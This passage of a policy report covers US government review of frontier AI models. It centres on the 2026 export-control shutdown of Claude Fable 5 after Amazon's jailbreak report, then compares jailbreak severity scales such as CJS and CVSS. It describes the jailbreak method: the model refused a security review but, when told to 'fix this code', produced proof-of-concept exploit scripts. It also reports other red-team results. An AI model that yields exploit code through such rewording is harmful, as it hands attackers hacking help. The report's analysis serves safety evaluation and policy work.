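The wording could also refer only to models the public already knew about. "Pulled back" could describe Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which went offline in June, or GPT-5.6, whose launch OpenAI limited. Together these would already be "several models". "Rejected", though, suggests a model that a lab wanted to release and could not. The sentence also refers to the administration as a whole, so the NSA may have supplied test results while someone else made the decision.

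Other evidence supports part of the claim. The NSA's deputy director had already confirmed the agency's role in testing, and OpenAI had acknowledged that a government request changed a launch, so government reviews quite likely do delay models sometimes. The article is weak evidence that officials have stopped a model the public has never heard of, and it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. VandeHei's account of the encryption findings fits the companies' statement from the day before, which suggests good access to the people involved, but this does not confirm the separate claim about rejected models.

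If the claim is true, it affects the sharing of findings as well as the companies' profits. A rejected model might never get a system card, so the NSA and one company could be the only ones who know what the agency found, while competitors build models with the same dangerous ability.

### Skilled testers or secret regulators?

The best argument for the NSA's role is its expertise. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, and they have classified tools for breaking codes and attacking networks. VandeHei overstates the case in calling it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models, given what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. But CAISI is much smaller, and its civilian offices are less suited to comparing a model's attacks with those of foreign spies.

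There are also good reasons to keep the benchmark classified. Published test questions would help labs train their models to pass, or to score just below the threshold, and could reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. Secure buildings also make it harder for another country to steal an unreleased model. In the comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brianna Rosen welcomed the classified benchmark as a step towards a more systematic approach, but also wanted the government to balance secrecy against transparency and oversight by Congress.

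The framework itself does not need to be secret. Officials could publish which kinds of developer should submit a model, how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it.

Frazier and Rozenshtein support voluntary review and do not oppose the NSA's involvement. Writing after the cancelled ceremony and before Trump signed the order, they objected to policy that depended on who had last called the president. They warned that without an order the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that officials set case by case. They also admitted that a classified benchmark would let officials favour some companies over others when choosing trusted partners, but thought the cyber threat was serious enough to justify it.

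The signed order met part of their objection by creating a process. But to outsiders who cannot read it, the process looks much like a series of private deals. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved.

The progressive Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion about licensing, based on the order of events. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. After seeing what happened to a competitor, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as a command. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm Stratfor, likewise describes OpenAI as acting under pressure. The federal government is also an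 important customer for many AI companies, which gives them another reason to agree to its requests.

The opposite view is that OpenAI made a sensible decision about a powerful model and got approval for a broad launch within two weeks. The published facts fit both accounts. No lab is publicly known to have refused such a request since June, so outsiders can't tell what would happen if one did. But companies probably don't feel entirely free to refuse, given the Fable 5 restriction.

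A compulsory system would have a weak legal basis. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a permit scheme unless a statute authorized it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. However, a court can review a decision only if someone challenges it. A lab that quietly delays a model after a call from officials may never sue, especially if it needs them to approve its next model.

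The Center for American Progress would let the president keep some of this power, because it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it fears that a president could use the same secret process to punish a company for criticism or give political allies early access. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

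## How did one jailbreak report take Claude Fable 5 offline?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The order followed a jailbreak report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a new classifier and promised to work more closely with the government.

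### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Testers found weaker jailbreaks. According to SC Media, the firm Trajectory Labs tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind Fable's safeguards and got it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days of repeated attempts with custom tools.

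Amazon's researchers began testing Fable 5 as soon as it was released, and found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to prevent this. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest published reconstruction of what happened next, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of other labs' models were also a concern.

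Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied this. It said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it does not share details of such discussions. The wording suggests that the government asked first, but Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the subject.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not report what they said. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Six separate discoveries would make the government's case much stronger, but Anthropic understood that the government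 had received only one potential jailbreak.

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining what it was. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Washington Examiner, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says President Trump had approved the decision to cut off access. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., little more than a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent.

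### What Amazon's researchers had found

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. She described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, added new code with deliberate flaws, and gave all of it to Mythos, Opus and Fable 5. Fable declined a request for a security review but complied when the researchers then told the models to "fix this code". After several more manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing whether the fixes worked.

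Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. That seems too generous to Anthropic, because Fable refused a request, then did much of the same work once the researchers reworded it. This is a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if the results are harmless. Anthropic itself treats it as a minor jailbreak.

The scripts are harder to judge. Moussouris describes them as tests of patches, but Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how someone could exploit the flaw. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a common way to test a patch is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still works. The same script could also help someone attack a computer without the patch. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on these "proofs of concept".

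Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in the report. For the one exploit, Anthropic tried eight other models, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker very little. It is weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself is harmless, because the flaws in the code seem to have been fairly easy to find. If the same rewording worked on harder code, Fable might find flaws that Haiku would miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no hacking abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its account does not describe a test on harder code.

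Most of the technical claims come from Anthropic or from Moussouris, an expert it chose. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Neither Amazon nor the Commerce Department has published a technical account that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

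### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

The two sides disagree about the report and about how Anthropic responded to it.

| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Anthropic knew that someone might jailbreak the model and released it anyway | The government knew the release date and did not object, or explicitly approved the release |
| Seriousness of the finding | It allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It was narrow, and other public models give the same help |
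| The government's evidence | Officials have not described it publicly | Officials gave only verbal evidence |
| Anthropic's response | It refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It did not refuse to resolve the problem |
| The order | A reluctant last resort | A disproportionate step, based on a misunderstanding |

The phrase about a cyber weapon comes from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, whom *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes at length. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Unnamed officials were blunter in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), where one source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that "this is not a real issue".

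Anthropic probably declined to withdraw the model voluntarily. Officials said it did, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable off the market. Anthropic also argued to officials that the jailbreak revealed no flaw in its safety systems, and they could easily have taken that argument as a refusal to do anything.

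It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to repair the safeguard. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice Anthropic could either withdraw the model or face an order. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and no published account gives the time between that notice and the ultimatum. The officials' complaint would be stronger if Anthropic had had two days and decided the finding needed no response than if it had had a few hours.

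Anthropic's complaint about "verbal evidence" referred to what the government had provided. In the same statement, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, along with a demonstration of the technique. So the company knew roughly what the jailbreak did, but not why officials thought it was dangerous. Without knowing their reasons, it could not easily correct a mistake or work out which repair would satisfy the officials.

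The officials' best argument is that someone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards reaches a more capable model than someone who gets past Haiku's, so it matters little that Haiku could write the same exploit. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic had itself promoted this view of the model. It says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic could therefore expect officials to worry about even a small gap in those safeguards.

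### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter required a licence, until further notice, before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account, reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

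Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They also apply inside the United States. If a company in Texas shares controlled technology with an Indian engineer in its office, the law can treat this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The department normally makes rules for a whole category of products, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

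Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States. Many businesses had built Claude into their own software, and requests sent through that software may not show who made them. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too, possibly including some of the people it needed to repair the safeguards. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

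According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those services. But the order applied to every foreign person, so even a Canadian hospital needed a licence. The firm says this use of the regulation has no precedent.

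Using a model also probably does not count as an export. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

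Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply the department might make, that access may gradually transfer the technology because foreign companies can use a model's answers to train their own models. The essay points out that the deemed-export rule exempts software in the form that computers run, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make access to it an export. The department could also argue that some individual answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

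Lawyers disagreed about how weak this made the order. Rozenshtein thought there was at least a plausible legal framework. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not settle the question until the department tries to impose similar controls again.

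### Reactions from security experts and Congress

On Monday 15 June, dozens of security professionals published an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the administration to "Free Fable". Nearly 150 people eventually signed it. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes the letter's argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". This conflicts with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. The signatories drew on their experience with these tools, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about the jailbreak itself.

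Their practical worry was that labs would remove abilities defenders need. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, wrote that the shutdown had hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans, who lost access without warning or a transition period.

In Congress, the objections came from both parties. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) is a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June from two Democrats and two Republicans, with twelve questions. Several ask about evidence:

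- What was the factual basis for finding a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models?
- Who carried out the technical evaluations?
- Could other models do the same things, including models that anyone can download, and had the department tested them against the same standard?

In the letter, the members also asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether they gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could resume. They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies a technology for control. They requested answers by 26 June.

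The Commerce Department's fullest public explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, appeared before the House foreign affairs committee. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to CAISI, another part of the department. Other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because "is informed" letters do not require such a review.

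Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with the timing. CAISI could have assessed the model before its release, but the government reportedly raised no objection then. The order came about a day after Jassy's call. The call may have led officials to look again at an evaluation they already had. Kessler's answer would then be literally true, but the call would still explain why the department acted when it did.

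### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think no developer can provide. Herrera and Nolan reported on the evening of 18 June that the models were still offline, although some accounts date their return to that day.

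Negotiations improved after Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, a change that people familiar with the talks said reduced friction. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported this and the first concession, a second letter from Lutnick on 26 June. The letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. More than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved, according to Bove.

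The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model, because they could vet a list of power companies and banks but not the general public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". It did not specify the progress. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

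The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post on X in which Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Under Executive Order 14409, however, the model did not need government approval.

Anthropic's main technical change was the new classifier. Its blocking rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a different rewording. Anthropic says the answers to the few requests that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.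 A blocked user may therefore get much the same help from the older model, so the change looks more useful for satisfying officials than for stopping attackers.

Anthropic does not say how much more often the classifier now flags harmless coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted such false alarms. In July, she complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that debugging is the daily work of defence. She argued that organisations without access to Mythos would suffer most and that other American labs now had a reason to make their own safeguards oversensitive, but she gave no measurements.

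Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models that month, so readers have only Anthropic's summary. If the summary is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, since Kessler cited CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks. The two positions can still be consistent, because CAISI's staff might have thought both that the safeguards were very good and that a model this capable was dangerous if anyone got past them.

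### What Anthropic promised

On 30 June Anthropic published a set of commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** Government testers will get expanded access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- **Notice of jailbreaks and misuse.** Anthropic will notify the government of significant cases and let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. Officials will also see its reports on attackers before publication.
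- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities in AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

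Anthropic was already doing some of this, having worked with government testers for nearly two years. The promises contain no deadlines or penalties, and it is unclear whether they were a condition of lifting the controls. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate.

The list includes no commitments from the government to Anthropic in return. Officials did not promise to put their evidence in writing, allow time for a repair or use the severity scale before restricting another model. Anthropic asked for some of this when it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Kessler instead told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

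### Was the jailbreak report the real cause?

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that on 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

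In late August Judge Rita Lin ruled that these measures were illegal. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* quotes Lin's finding that they came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". A separate case about the designation was still pending. Lin's ruling did not concern the export order, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to it. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Senator Mark Warner, who accepted that some models might need export restrictions, questioned whether security was the real motive.

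A dispute over access to Mythos probably mattered more. Officials had approved access for 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Axios reported that the administration threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks before the shutdown. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the company promptly when asked, without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

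So some officials already wanted the restriction, and the Commerce Department had the legal tool ready when Amazon's report arrived. The report may have determined the timing and given officials a concrete reason to act. The same report about another company's model would quite possibly have led only to a few phone calls and a new classifier. In April, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which is a more serious kind of finding, and GPT-5.5 was still on the market in June. The administration would say that GPT-5.5 fell below the bar set by Mythos, but it has not published that bar, so outsiders can't tell how much the restriction reflected the model's danger and how much it reflected officials' distrust of its maker.

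Jassy's position also mattered. Officials are likely to take a warning seriously when it comes from a company that has invested billions of dollars in the developer it is criticising. An independent researcher therefore can't use this case to judge how likely a report is to lead to a shutdown.

The case does show that a finder can tell the developer first, as the software industry recommends, and still lose control of what happens next. Amazon did not publish its method, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. Once officials had the report, they could restrict the model before Anthropic had repaired the safeguard, and neither company could stop them. Amazon stepped back from the negotiations. One of its engineers said that some colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched", while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

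## How can the severity of a jailbreak be judged?

Anthropic and the officials who restricted Fable 5 disagreed about the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic called it narrow, the officials described it as a way to operate a cyber weapon, and they had no accepted measure for judging which description was more accurate. Anthropic concluded that there was no standard to help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first or governments decide when to act. At the start of July 2026, it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners.

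Classifying jailbreaks as narrow or universal is too crude a way to judge their severity. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may give attackers nothing useful, while a narrow one might expose an unknown flaw in software that every bank runs.

### How software flaws got a common score

Security teams once rated software flaws in incompatible ways too. An advisory council to the US government published the first Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in 2005. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, now owns it and lets anyone use it for free. An analyst answers set questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish a short code that records how they derived it, so analysts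 who disagree about a score can see which answers they differ on.

CVSS also has well-known faults. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, without reflecting whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The article cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. A newer system estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days, and can reportedly cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the repair work. CISA no longer bases federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision procedure that accounts for more of the circumstances.

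These are mainly problems with using a CVSS score as the only reason to act. CVSS still gives companies and agencies a common way to describe a flaw, which they lacked for the Fable 5 jailbreak.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

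| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | The model works at the level of an expert, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
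| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on expertise in prompting AI models. A jailbreak that takes a prompting specialist weeks to reproduce might still yield an attack that few human hackers could write. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If a model lists a hundred supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the skill to identify those three.

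The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4. If it is 0, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, or "informational", however easy the jailbreak is to find and use.

Assessors may raise the provisional level if they think it understates the real risk, but they may not lower it. The draft suggests three reasons for raising it:

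- The jailbreak produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
- Nobody can fix the jailbreak soon.
- It becomes much worse in combination with another unfixed finding.

This rule makes it harder for a developer to argue a score down. However, it is unclear whether assessors can also raise the score of a finding that got a zero, since scoring ends at that point.

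Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, and the four companies named as drafting CJS belong to the Forum, so the proposal may well have developed from CJS. The US government has not said publicly whether it uses either scale, though its unpublished framework for testing models might contain one.

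### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

The draft's main example uses Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in Log4j. Log4j is a free component that a huge number of applications use to record events. An attacker could take control of a server by getting it to record a particular line of text.

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe because it gave attackers a new capability. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would add no capability and be rated CJS-0, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases.

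Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10, the maximum, because it describes the flaw itself. A jailbreak score instead describes what an attacker gains by using the model, so it makes sense for the score to fall as other tools become as capable. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a lab reading an old report would have to score the jailbreak again.

The example also shows why assessors need room for judgement. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability exposes a large part of the internet. The sum could then be misleadingly low. The draft's first reason for raising a level covers this case.

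### Scoring the Amazon report

On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in Amazon's report is CJS-0, because weaker models produced the same results and an attacker therefore gained nothing new.

The administration has not published a score, so its side of the comparison below is reconstructed from officials' statements that Mythos-class models were uniquely dangerous. On this view, the relevant gain is what the technique might unlock in such a model, which could be much more than it unlocked in Amazon's experiment.

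| Axis | Anthropic's evidence | The administration's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models gave the same answers | High, because the technique opens up a model that hacks better than others |
| Breadth | Not needed | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws and might work on many more |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | Moderate, because a simple rewording worked but the scripts took several more manual steps |
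| Discoverability | Not needed | Fairly high, because Amazon's staff found it within about two days of the release |
| Result | CJS-0 | Perhaps CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Anthropic and the administration reach different results almost entirely because they measure capability gain against different baselines. Anthropic compares the answers in the report with what other public models can produce, while the officials compare a jailbroken Fable 5 with attackers having no access to a model of its class. Anthropic could accept most of the administration's entries for the last three axes without changing its own result.

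Anthropic's comparison fits the draft better, since the draft measures what an attacker gains beyond existing tools. Testers could settle much of the remaining dispute by trying the same rewording on programs with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 found those flaws too, the officials' high score would be justified. If the classifiers blocked the reworded request, Anthropic's score of zero would be much more convincing.

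### Who chooses the baseline?

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to grade them low. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies being assessed will have the same credibility problem as software vendors' scores of their own flaws. The rule against lowering a score helps only a little, because the developer makes the most important choice earlier, when it picks the tools for the comparison and decides whether they match what the jailbroken model did.

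The article recommends that an independent organization own the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and its founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, CISA, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The article's author is another founding member, and so has a stake in the recommendation. A new owner would not be enough if developers still did the scoring in private. A rule like FIRST's would help more. If a company had to publish its score on each axis and the tools it used as a baseline, outsiders could repeat the comparison without seeing the jailbreak.

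The baseline also rises as public models improve. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten UK AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models practise attacks. A jailbreak that would have given attackers a great advantage in June might give them little by the following summer.

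Judging a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools is reasonable for a single lab, because refusing to give an answer that attackers can easily get elsewhere barely slows them down and inconveniences defenders. But if every lab does this and counts a jailbroken Grok 4.5 as an existing tool, SpaceXAI's weak safeguards lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at every other company. Each lab could then truthfully report zero severity for one jailbreak after another while attackers became much more capable.

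The draft's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could mean everything a public model can do or only what it does for an ordinary user. The narrower meaning would be safer, because a company could not use another company's broken safeguard to excuse its own.

A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum once it is public. This is a sensible way to measure immediate danger, but a researcher who thinks a lab is ignoring a finding could raise its severity score by publishing it.

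The four axes also don't measure what a jailbroken model can access. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems. The same technique is far more dangerous when used on the agent, and the business that set up the agent may be the only one that knows what it can do. The axes don't measure whether anyone is actually misusing a jailbreak either, although Anthropic's June announcement gives a jailbreak that someone is using against power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class.

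### Scales for other kinds of harm

CJS covers only hacking, so a universal jailbreak that gives reliable instructions for a biological weapon has no CJS level, although it could be worse than anything on the scale. Extending the method to biological weapons would be difficult. Assessors can run an exploit on a test machine, but they can't safely test a pathogen, and some of what they would need to know about attackers' existing abilities is probably classified.

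CNAS proposes a scale that could apply to any subject, with four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion roughly match breadth and discoverability. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the released content is, with a low rating for anything already available, so assessors must still choose a baseline. Depth, the main addition, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that lasts through a long conversation or agent task. This matters for hacking because a real intrusion takes many steps. CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA organise the assessment, which would reduce the developer's influence over the result.

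Other scales grade the model's answer without considering what attackers could get elsewhere. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, rates them from 0 to 10 with its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes scoring modules for illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. Each module measures how much prohibited content an answer contains. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the anthrax test checks for particular stages of production and numerical details, and an answer must score at least 70% to qualify for a bounty. This scoring is easier to repeat than a judgement about capability gain, but an answer copied from a public document could score well.

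*JADES* (2025), an academic paper, describes a scoring method that divides a harmful question into smaller ones and weights them by importance. An AI judge grades the answer to each on a five-step scale from "not answered at all" to "perfectly answered", and the weighted grades determine the total score. The paper reports that some jailbroken answers appeared to comply but were subtly wrong. A score based only on whether the model refused would overstate the severity of such a jailbreak. CJS could use a method like this to check the quality of answers before anyone estimates the capability gain.

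*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes grading models rather than jailbreaks. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards. The proposal follows the categories that the United States already uses for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. With these levels, officials would have had a public standard for saying that Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5, but they would still have needed a separate standard to judge Amazon's jailbreak.

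### Can any model resist every jailbreak?

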